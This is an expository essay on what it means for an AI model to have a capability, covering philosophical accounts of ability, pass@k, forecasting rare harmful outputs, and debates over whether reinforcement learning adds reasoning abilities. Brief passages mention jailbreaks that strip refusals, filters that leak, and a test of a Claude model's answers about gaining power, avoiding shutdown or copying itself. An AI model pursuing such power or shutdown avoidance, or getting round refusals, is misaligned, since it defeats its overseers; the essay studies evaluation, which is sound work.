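Context also determines what counts as "sufficiently high". Jaster compares ability to tallness. A boy may be tall for his kindergarten class but not tall when he is trying to reach the window sill. Someone who has driven only once or twice can truthfully say "I can drive" when a car needs moving across an empty car park and "I can't drive" when it has to cross a crowded city.

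Which situations are relevant depends on context too. Kittle's *Abilities to do otherwise* describes Ann, who wants to take her frail father, Julian, out for coffee. She asks her brother whether Julian can walk, meaning less than 50 metres on flat ground. Her brother has a steep driveway, so he might want to know whether Julian can walk down a slope.

On Kittle's view, Ann's interests determine which of Julian's abilities she is asking about, not which abilities he has. The same could be said of Jane and her stolen bike.

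### Two golfers and three judges

Suppose two golfers attempt the same short putt. In ordinary conditions, one holes it 10% of the time and the other 90%. Three people want to know whether each golfer can hole it.

For a club coach choosing someone for the team, the relevant situations are ordinary match days over a whole season, and the coach wants a success rate of at least 80%. For a bookmaker taking bets on the next putt, the relevant situations are those that match today's green, the weather and the golfer's health. A film-maker needs one shot of the ball dropping into the hole and has time for fifty tries.

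The film-maker's threshold follows from the formula for pass@k. If the tries are independent, a golfer who succeeds 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9^50 chance, or 99.5%, of at least one success in 50 tries. A film-maker who requires a 95% chance of getting the shot in 50 tries needs a golfer with a success rate of at least 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%.

| Judge | Success rate required | 10% golfer | 90% golfer |
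|---|---|---|---|
| Coach | 80% | can't | can |
| Bookmaker | none, sets odds | 9 to 1 against | 9 to 1 on |
| Film-maker | 5.8% | can | can |

The coach and the film-maker give opposite answers about the 10% golfer, though they agree on how well the golfer putts. The bookmaker doesn't need a yes or no, because the success rate determines the fair odds.

Suppose the better golfer has a sore wrist that cuts today's success rate to 45%. The bookmaker changes the odds to 11 to 9 against. The coach, who is thinking about the whole season, can still say the golfer can hole short putts. The bookmaker and the coach have different situations in mind, whereas the coach and the film-maker differed mainly in how much success they required.

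Jaster doesn't provide these thresholds, which depend on what each judge wants to do and how bad a failure would be. This makes the success view flexible, but a listener may learn very little from a bare "can". A company could truthfully tell one audience that its model has an ability and tell another that it doesn't, based on the same test results.

### Failing before trying

Storrs-Fox argues that the share of tries that fail doesn't measure how fallible an ability is, because people can also fail before they try. In one example, Emma has no aversion to red sweets and succeeds whenever she tries to take one, but an error in her brain sometimes distracts her before she has decided to take one.

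Suppose this error occurs in 5 of 100 situations and Emma takes a sweet in the other 95. If we count only the situations in which she tries, she succeeds in 95 out of 95 and her ability looks infallible, even though there is a 5% risk that she won't take a sweet.

Jaster's answer to Lehrer's example doesn't work here. We would have to call Emma totally unable to take a sweet if we treated none of the situations in which she tries as relevant, and infallible if we included any of them. Counting intentions or decisions instead of tries doesn't help either, since forming an intention can also go wrong. Jaster recognizes that the ability to intend may be fallible, but treats that as a separate question.

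Someone who wants to know how well Emma does once she tries may be content with the 100% figure, but someone who needs her to take a sweet will care about the 95%. Thinkingbox measures something like the second figure, because an agent that never starts on a refund fails just like one that refunds the wrong customer.

Storrs-Fox proposes to start from successes. The key notion is the *fragility* of a success, which is roughly how lucky the person was to achieve it:

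1. Take a realistic situation in which the person does A.
2. Consider the situations that could easily have happened instead, through a similar chain of causes.
3. Leave out any in which the person intentionally doesn't do A.
4. The fragility of the success is the share of the remaining situations in which the person doesn't do A.
5. Repeat this for every realistic situation in which the person does A. The fallibility of the ability is the lowest fragility found.

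If Emma's 100 situations are all close to one another, the five distractions now count, so her ability is 5% fallible. The third step covers cases such as a professional golfer who misses on purpose to make Austin feel better, where the miss is not evidence of the professional's ability or lack of it.

Under the last step, only the person's best way of doing A counts. A golfer who learns an unreliable trick shot doesn't become worse at holing the putt, because the ordinary shot is still available. Elicitation follows a similar principle.

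Storrs-Fox's proposal also fits the modal analysis, which requires only one relevant possible success. When a poor shot says "I can hit that pigeon" about one on a distant roof, the claim usually sounds false. Storrs-Fox suggests that a hit counts only if it isn't too fragile, so one success is still enough as long as it isn't a fluke.

Storrs-Fox says the proposal is incomplete. It covers only specific abilities, and it needs a theory of which situations are realistic and which are close. Both probably depend on context, and so does how much fragility is too much. The proposal therefore still needs thresholds like those Jaster leaves to the speaker, but for realism, closeness and fragility.

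### Slight potentials

Barbara Vetter's own theory requires neither trying nor a minimum success rate. Vetter's *Potentiality and Possibility* (2010) groups the fragility of a glass with the ability to play the piano. Both are *potentialities*, properties of individual objects that Vetter defines only by what they lead to, such as breaking or playing the piano, without mentioning a blow or an attempt. According to Metaphysics of Entanglement's *Formalizing Potentiality*, a handout on Vetter's later book, potentialities include all dispositions and abilities and some other properties.

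Potentialities come in degrees. Vetter places ordinary dispositions such as fragility towards the lower end of the scale, and dispositions that express a law of nature at the top. Even a slight potential counts, so a thick pane of glass that would survive most blows has some potential to break, and Kenny's darts player has some potential to hit the bullseye, even if nobody would call it an ability.

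Like the modal analysis, Vetter's definition sets the bar barely above zero, but it distinguishes degrees of potential above that bar. It is less clear how to measure those degrees, because a success rate is a share of attempts and the definition doesn't refer to attempts.

### A success rate of 5%

Suppose that an AI model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, and that being asked to do the task counts as trying or intending to do it. (Philosophers who adapt the conditional analysis to AI models have to say what trying amounts to for a machine.)

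On the conditional analysis, the model can't do the task, because it isn't true that it would succeed if it tried. The only exceptions are the attempts that succeed, when it does have the specific ability.

On Fara's account, whether the model has the ability depends on why the other 95% of attempts fail. If they fail by chance, and a disposition has to make success more likely than failure, the model has no disposition to succeed and therefore no ability. But if a badly worded prompt is masking the disposition, the model has the ability, and a better prompt should raise the success rate considerably.

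According to Jaster, whether the model can do the task depends on the purpose. The coach would say that it can't. With fifty tries, the film-maker would have a 92% chance of at least one success, just short of the 95% required, and would also say that it can't. With 59 tries, the chance would reach 95%, and the film-maker would say that it can.

On Storrs-Fox's account, how fallible an ability is depends on which situations count as close, so a 5% success rate doesn't determine it. Suppose the model uses a good method in one attempt out of twenty, and the method always works. If only situations in which it uses the same method count as close, its successes aren't fragile and its ability is infallible. If it chose the method by luck, all the attempts count and its ability is 95% fallible.

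On Vetter's view, the model has at least a slight potential to do the task. That may be worth knowing if a single success could do serious harm. But slight potentials are very common, and a rule that applied to every model with any potential to cause harm might cover almost all models.

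## The language model that outputs random words

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin imagine a language model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and draws each token at random, giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. UNIFORM therefore has some chance of producing any text that another language model can produce, including a correct proof or a working computer virus. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular 20-token answer only once in 10^100 attempts on average.

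On Vetter's view, UNIFORM has a slight potential to do anything that a language model can do. On the modal analysis, it is even able to do all these things, as long as condition C doesn't fix the outcomes of the random draws. Harding and Sharadin think UNIFORM is able to do very little. They set out what a better account would have to explain, then adapt the conditional analysis of human ability to AI models.

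### What counts as success, and what counts as the model

Harding and Sharadin are interested in general abilities, such as adding two-digit numbers. To test whether a model has such an ability, a tester first has to choose a set of queries and a success condition. For addition, each query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output is their sum. A query differs from an input because the tester can present the same pair of numbers to the model in many wordings.

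The tester also has to decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the sampling method, the prompt and any content filters. They admit that this is largely a convention. If testers hold some feature fixed in every evaluation of a model, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model.

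### Three requirements

The simplest test is to give the model one query under one set of background conditions and conclude that it has the ability if and only if it succeeds. Harding and Sharadin explain the problem with this test by imagining Kevin, who says he can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Suppose Kevin looks at one forged vase and calls it a forgery. He may have guessed, so we would want to see him judge a range of vases. Reliability should therefore matter in an account of capability, because the more reliably a model does something, the stronger the evidence that it can do it. UNIFORM succeeds too rarely to count as reliable.

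Kevin might also fail because he is distracted or the room is dark, but he still has the ability. Cognitive scientists call the ability *competence* and what someone does on a given occasion *performance*. A language model's performance may improve when the prompt contains worked examples, or change completely in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. The account should explain how the ability can stay the same while the performance changes.

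One could meet both requirements by saying that a model is able to do a task if it does the task reliably under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people who work on machine learning have something like this in mind. But Kevin could judge every vase correctly and still be unable to detect forgeries. He may have seen all these vases before and memorized the answers, or he may be picking out the vases in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries.

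Harding and Sharadin call the third requirement *non-coincidence*. In their language model example, a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it is not evidence that the model can add. The same is true if the model is told to output a random number between 50 and 60 and happens to choose 57.

This problem has occurred in real evaluations. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Researchers found that it relied largely on simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples they wrote so that those rules would give the wrong answer. Another group found that GPT-4 had memorized most of a dataset meant to test causal reasoning.

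### The conditional analysis of model abilities

To deal with coincidence, Harding and Sharadin return to the idea that being able to do something means succeeding if one tries. They define the ability this way: a model can do A if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing A, the model succeeds in doing A.

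They use "trying" to mean producing output directed at the task, without implying that the model has a will or an intention. A model can attempt a task without trying in this sense. If it answers 57 because the user told it to, it isn't trying to add, so its answer isn't evidence of whether it can add.

Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test with two parts. A model is trying to do a task if:

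- its output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task
- its output stays the same when someone changes the input in a way that doesn't matter to the task

If the model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that always outputs 57 fails this test because its answer doesn't change with the numbers, and the one that outputs a random number fails because its answer changes even when only the wording does. A model can pass the test and still be wrong. If it answers 58 to both wordings, and 59 when 23 becomes 24, it seems to be adding incorrectly.

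UNIFORM will very occasionally pass by luck. If every answer is a single token and the tester makes one change of each kind, UNIFORM gives the same answer to both wordings about once in 100,000 tests. Only about one in 100,000 of those passes has the correct answer, so UNIFORM still doesn't count as able to add.

The test is harder to apply to other tasks. Harding and Sharadin point out that for translation, almost any change to the input may matter. It is also unclear how much rewording would rule out memorization. No behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, so testers may have to look inside the model.

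Sampling can also make a model fail the second part of the test, even if both of its answers come from attempts at addition. A model that adds correctly 60% of the time might answer 57 to one wording and 58 to the other just because of the random draw. A tester would have to run each wording many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

### 27% or 90%

Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into an evaluation procedure:

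1. Decide what counts as success and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Run the model on every query under each set of conditions.
4. Using a test fixed in advance, discard the outputs that are not directed at the task.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it succeeds reliably in the outputs that remain.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs under the best conditions anyone has found. It refuses in 700 of them and tries to do the task in the other 300, getting 270 right. Its success rate is 27% overall and 90% when it tries. By the golf coach's standard of at least 80%, the model can do the task if we count only the outputs where it tries, as Harding and Sharadin's procedure does, but not if we count all of them.

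The model's overall success rate is 27% because it tries 30% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those tries. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain how different techniques work. Putting worked examples in the prompt can make a model more likely to try the right task. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Training on human ratings of a model's answers, which companies use to discourage harmful output, mostly makes it less likely to try. If such training made the model try only 3% of the time, its overall success rate would fall to 2.7%, but it might still succeed in 90% of its tries.

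A customer who needs answers gets them only 27% of the time from this model and may not care why the rest fail. But if the task is harmful, the 90% figure may be more informative, since a jailbreak could remove the refusals. Some evidence suggests that measuring both helps. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that predictions of AI systems' performance improved when they included propensities (what a system tends to do) as well as capabilities.

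The 90% figure can be misleading if the model tries mostly when the query is easy. It also becomes less certain as the number of tries falls. Three successes in three tries give a rate of 100%, but a model that succeeds in only 37% of its tries would get the same result 5% of the time. Harding and Sharadin accept that judgements of reliability should depend on how many outputs the tester has thrown away. They advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

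If safety training worked perfectly, the model would never try, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, just as Lehrer would take a red sweet if he tried. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that such training had removed the ability. They could amend the definition to require that the model have some action "practically available" that would lead to success. They suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces a text that carries out the action. But UNIFORM gives every text some probability, so someone would have to decide how much is enough.

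### Content filters as masks

Companies often put a content filter between a model and its users. Suppose a filter blocks every harmful answer of a certain kind. Harding and Sharadin say that the model still has the ability to give such answers, but the model and filter together do not. The filter is a mask, like the packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

They distinguish the model's general ability from its *deployment-specific* ability, which is what it can do in the setting where people will use it. To measure the deployment-specific ability, a tester varies only the conditions that could vary in that setting. On a chat website, users can usually change the prompt but not the filter. If the filter is perfect, the model has the general ability but lacks the deployment-specific one.

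*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison with a glass in a protective box. Shaking the box measures the fragility of the glass and box together. The paper recommends that every evaluation say which system it measures, and suggests that safety evaluations may need to look more closely at the model underneath the filters. Real filters sometimes let harmful answers through, just as a strong enough shake can break the glass inside its box.

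A product may be unable to do something that the model inside it can do. A company that tests only the product would learn little about what could happen if someone obtained the model without its filter.

### How reliable is "reliably"?

Harding and Sharadin don't say what success rate counts as reliable. In a footnote they add that the threshold depends on the capability. For some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, we may be concerned if the model does it in even one situation.

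Other definitions include an explicit threshold but don't fix its value. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them. If the probability is practically zero, the task is impossible for the model, and if it is at least δ, the model has a stable capability instead of making "lucky guesses". The tasks in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning. But δ can be any number above 0 and up to 1. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires average performance to be significantly above a baseline τ and to hold up under small changes in wording. A model could meet the requirement on average performance by doing very well on some queries and failing on others.

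So two testers could follow Harding and Sharadin's procedure exactly, get 90%, and disagree about whether the model has the ability.

### A hundred samples and a checker

Harding and Sharadin require reliable success only under some set of background conditions, and the sampling method is one of those conditions. It seems to follow, though they don't discuss it, that a model can meet this requirement even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 5% of attempts, and automatic tests can identify the correct ones. The sampling method could be to draw 100 programs and return the first that passes. If the draws are independent, the chance of getting at least one correct program is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

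Drawing several samples has turned "can sometimes" into "can reliably" without changing the model. Harding and Sharadin could hardly object to the sampling itself, since one of the changes they cite as improving performance but not the underlying ability is self-consistency, a method that draws several answers and keeps the most common one.

The condition about trying may rule this out, and it does seem to rule out UNIFORM. If a calculator checked UNIFORM's answers and kept drawing until one was right, the combination would add perfectly. It would even pass the behavioural test, because its answer would change with the numbers and not with the wording. But it would pass because of the calculator, and UNIFORM's individual outputs would still have nothing to do with the question. A tester can avoid this problem by applying the test to each of the model's outputs before the calculator checks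 it.

This doesn't exclude the model that writes correct programs 5% of the time. Its failures may be programs that are clearly meant to solve the problem but contain a bug. The best explanation of all 100 programs would then be that they are directed at the task, so the tester would have no reason to discard any of them.

Harding and Sharadin also want to exclude background conditions that do the model's work for it, such as a prompt that gives away the answer. The calculator does this because it has to work out the sum itself, but a test suite can recognize a correct program without containing one. They could also say that the model and the checker together form a new model, as they do for especially complex software built around a model. But they don't say how complex the software must be, and a loop that draws 100 samples is quite simple.

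The account therefore seems to let a very low success rate count as an ability when checking takes little effort. The number of samples a tester allows can then matter more than the success threshold. But this depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded, and they can't be when a support agent sends refunds to the wrong customers.

Looking at what a model can do in a specific deployment helps only partly. A user of a chat website can't change the sampling method, but can send the same request 100 times and check the answers. Whether the user can recognize a correct answer depends on the user's abilities as well as the model's.

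### One output in a million

If a single harmful output matters, so does the number of requests a model receives. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a million. A test with 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of producing no harmful answers. Over a billion requests, the model would give about 1,000 harmful answers on average, and the chance of it giving none is roughly e^−1000, which is effectively zero.

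That calculation assumes that every request carries the same risk. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a billion requests include a million dangerous ones. The expected number of harmful answers is then one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to predict such outputs from a much smaller test. They start with each request's *elicitation probability*, the share of a model's answers to it that show the behaviour. A request the model refuses every time in a short test may still have an elicitation probability above zero.

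The method is based on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in a thousand has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

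To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the highest scores should often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

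They tried this on requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. In most of these experiments, they computed the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest request were that close. An underestimate gives a developer false reassurance, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

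In another experiment, they gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by about 5 percentage points on average. But they warn that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in a more open-ended situation.

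Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most a thousand times larger than the original test, still well short of a billion requests, because checking forecasts at that scale would have cost too much. They also assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as earlier ones, but attackers may learn from failure and change their approach.

The results matter for Harding and Sharadin's account because Jones and colleagues distinguish two kinds of risk. *Worst-query risk* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest request. If it is high, there is a prompt that reliably produces the harmful output, and the model probably has the ability in Harding and Sharadin's ordinary sense. *Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one of many requests produces the output when the model answers each request once:

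aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single request is very risky. Someone is then likely to get a harmful answer, even though no prompt reliably produces one.

An exception for harmful capabilities should cover such a model, but extending it to every model that could possibly produce the output would also include UNIFORM. We can distinguish the two models by how many harmful outputs we expect from each. UNIFORM's chance of producing a particular 20-token set of instructions in a billion attempts is about 10^−91. Even if it did produce them, a reader would have to know which of the billion outputs to trust.

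### Domains, circuits and difficulty

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's definition to explain what capability evaluations measure. Other definitions of a capability treat occasional success differently.

One approach limits each capability to a domain of inputs. For example, a model can add two-digit numbers if its outputs approximately match the correct sums for all pairs of two-digit numbers. On this view, Kevin can detect forgeries among the vases he has memorized, and the claim doesn't cover other vases. We then don't need to ask what he was trying to do. But someone still has to decide how closely the outputs must match, so "approximately" has the same problem as "reliably".

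Another approach identifies a capability with a *circuit*, a part of the neural network that carries out a particular computation. On this view, a model that contains a circuit for addition has the capability to add, even if the circuit is rarely active. This approach doesn't require a success rate. UNIFORM presumably has no circuit for addition, while a model that refuses all harmful requests might contain circuits for carrying them out. However, circuits are hard to find in a large model, and failing to find one doesn't show that it isn't there.

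Voudouris and colleagues offer a fuller alternative, treating a capability as a disposition that comes in degrees. They measure it by how the probability of success changes as the task becomes more demanding. They treat propensities as dispositions that vary with incentives, such as signs that someone is monitoring the model. Their distinction between capabilities and propensities is close to Harding and Sharadin's distinction between succeeding and trying.

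They argue that an average score measures neither. Suppose someone tested the temperature of a cup of tea with eight checks, such as whether it melts chocolate or makes you flinch. If five came out positive, the tea would score 62.5%, but that isn't its temperature, and a different set of checks would have given a different score. The same objection seems to apply to the 90% in the earlier example, because it is also an average over whatever queries the tester happened to choose.

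To measure a model's arithmetic ability, Voudouris and colleagues would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and record the success rate at each level. A model that averages 30% might almost always succeed on problems with up to three steps and almost never on longer ones.

This approach could also help with tasks that are too dangerous to test. Engineers can estimate the strength of a material without loading it until it breaks. Similarly, Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing models on harmless tasks that make similar demands, then extending the curve to the dangerous ones. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features make a mathematical problem or a cyberattack difficult for a language model. For dangerous tasks, they think the main scientific challenge is to find features that the harmless and harmful versions share.

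## Whether training gives a model new abilities or makes rare successes common

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts may solve it half the time after further training. One could say that the model has learned to solve the problem, or that it could solve it all along and now does so more often. Researchers disagree about which description fits the training behind today's reasoning models. The dispute grew after Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that this training adds no new capacity.

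### Rewarding correct answers

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces outputs, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In the kind discussed here, the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code.

GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to the same problem. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight answers is right, that answer scores about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

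The training therefore cannot work unless the model sometimes succeeds, so it is plausible that training only makes rare successes common.

### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, compared base models with versions that other groups had trained in this way. For maths, they mostly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), plus an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. Their six maths benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American contest for strong high-school students. They also tested the models on coding and on maths problems with pictures. They typically drew 128 answers per problem on the larger maths benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME.

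The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

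Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 steps, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer problems than before. But when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same problems, three of the six finished slightly above the base model with 256 attempts, and all six solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the problems. So the evidence that base models catch up when given many attempts is stronger than the evidence that training makes models worse under those conditions.

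Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the more typical of the base model's own solutions, which suggests that the base model could have written them itself. But this test covered only two problems. By contrast, a distilled model, which learns from solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base at both small and large *k*. They concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning doesn't.

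### Pass@k as a measure of capacity

This conclusion depends on how Yue and colleagues define capacity. They count a problem as within a model's potential if any of *k* answers is correct. This is a version of the modal analysis, on which one success in a relevant possible world is enough, except that the search is limited to *k* answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the same idea to measure the effect of training, as pass@256 after training minus pass@256 before. A negative result means that training has shrunk the set of problems the model can reach.

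*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of tasks on which a model's success rate is at least τ, and proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all possible thresholds. At *k* = 1, every threshold has the same weight. As *k* grows, more of the weight falls on thresholds near zero, and at *k* = 1,024 half of it is on thresholds below 0.07%. With unlimited attempts, pass@k is the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success.

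With a high threshold, the same experiments support the opposite conclusion. On Minerva, training a 7-billion-parameter model increased both the number of problems it almost always solved and the number it never solved in 128 attempts. Training therefore added abilities if having one requires near-certain success, but removed some if a single success in 128 attempts is enough.

Yue and colleagues chose the low threshold because they wanted to know whether correct solutions were already among the base model's possible outputs, not whether the model was useful. That is a reasonable way to investigate where the solutions come from, but it doesn't settle what "ability" should mean.

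### Guessing a three-digit number

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right about once in a thousand tries, so its chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 tries is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. On average, it would get 19 of the 30 problems right at least once, as many as the trained model solved on AIME 2024.

A single correct answer in 1,024 attempts is therefore very weak evidence that a model can solve the problem. With 256 attempts, the random program would still find the answer 23% of the time, but with eight it would do so less than 1% of the time. Counting successes also helps. Random guessing would produce five or more correct answers in 1,024 attempts only about 0.4% of the time. (A real model's guesses aren't uniform, and one that could rule out most of the numbers would do better than this.)

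Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k*, even drawing tokens at random would produce a correct solution, as it would for Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM. They argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic number. But a model needs far fewer guesses to hit a three-digit answer than to write out a whole solution by chance.

They also checked whether guessing could explain the pattern. They removed 12 of the AIME problems because the base model could occasionally answer them without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the school-level benchmark, and for 5 of 6 in AIME, leaving out one unclear case. The base models also caught up on coding problems, where passing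 all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible. So guessing can't explain the whole pattern, although the check on AIME covers very few problems.

An agent is also unlikely to pass a Thinkingbox task by guessing, because it has to leave a company's databases in exactly the right state. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on that benchmark. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in each of the five invented organizations, but its pass@20 hardly changed. This fits Yue and colleagues' account, at least for up to 20 attempts.

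### Requiring correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives base models credit for bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer.)

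Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a trained version, and had a smaller model check each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. When solutions counted only if their reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every value of *k* up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. Training made little difference on two easier benchmarks and brought no improvement on Minerva. The checking model also makes mistakes, though the researchers confirmed some of its hardest judgements by hand.

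This is a good objection to pass@k on contest problems, but it doesn't show that the trained model's reasoning is new. A base model that reasoned correctly once in 5,000 attempts would have an 81% chance of never doing so in 1,024. Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely, even though it rewards only the answer, if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. But the proof assumes that each group of sampled answers includes both right and wrong ones, so it describes a model that already succeeds sometimes and comes to reason correctly more often.

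### Longer training

Perhaps the models that Yue and colleagues tested hadn't trained for long enough to gain new abilities. In 2025, "ProRL" reported that an unusually long period of reinforcement learning had expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL with its base model on puzzles such as graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. On networks with 15 points, the base model succeeded in 10% of single attempts and ProRL in all of them, but the base model also solved every puzzle when it had 512 attempts at each. On networks with 20 points, the base model's success rate was 0% with one or two attempts, while ProRL's was 88% with one and 98% with two. On the smaller networks, training seems to have made rare successes common. The results on the larger ones don't show whether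 training added an ability, because a base model that fails with one or two attempts might still succeed with hundreds.

The strongest evidence from 2026 against new abilities comes from Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*. Yang compared 20 trained models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from, using eight attempts at each physics or maths problem. Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

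- *finishing*: the model completes its answer more often before it reaches the length limit
- *reliability*: the answers it completes are right more often
- *reach*: it solves problems that the original model answered wrongly in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

On physics, with each model at the length limit used in its training, the average gain was 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. The gain from reach was at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four sets of problems.

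Eight failures don't show that a model can't solve a problem, so Yang looked more closely at 144 cases where only the trained model had succeeded. Yang gave the original model 56 more attempts at 121 of these, and it solved 87 of them. After further checks, only five of the 144 remained as physics problems that the original model got wrong in substance every time. Two of those five came from the later version of ProRL.

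Yang's definition lowers measured reach because it doesn't count problems the trained model solved if the original model failed every attempt but ran out of space in some of them. Counting these problems would raise the figure for the later ProRL to 6.7 points, although no other model would exceed 2.1. All the original models had also already gone through distillation, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. Reach was somewhat higher in most of the larger models, but part of that difference came from a strict answer checker, and Yang leaves open whether reach really grows with size. That question matters because the largest model in the comparison had only 32 billion parameters.

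### Learning from a model that never succeeds

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the model first gets some help with problems it fails on every attempt. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem, then picked ten problems it solved only after many attempts and ten it never solved. The model studied a teacher's solutions to those 20 problems before ordinary reinforcement learning began. The researchers repeated the whole procedure three times.

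Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, a large gain from so few examples, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. But learning from a teacher's solutions is a form of distillation, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation adds new abilities. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can add them on its own.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this on a much simpler task. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds 3 to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying both in that order turns 52841 into 28415 and then 58415. Qu taught three small models each operation separately, but never showed them a problem that mixed the two. All three carried out the single operations almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts at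 each.

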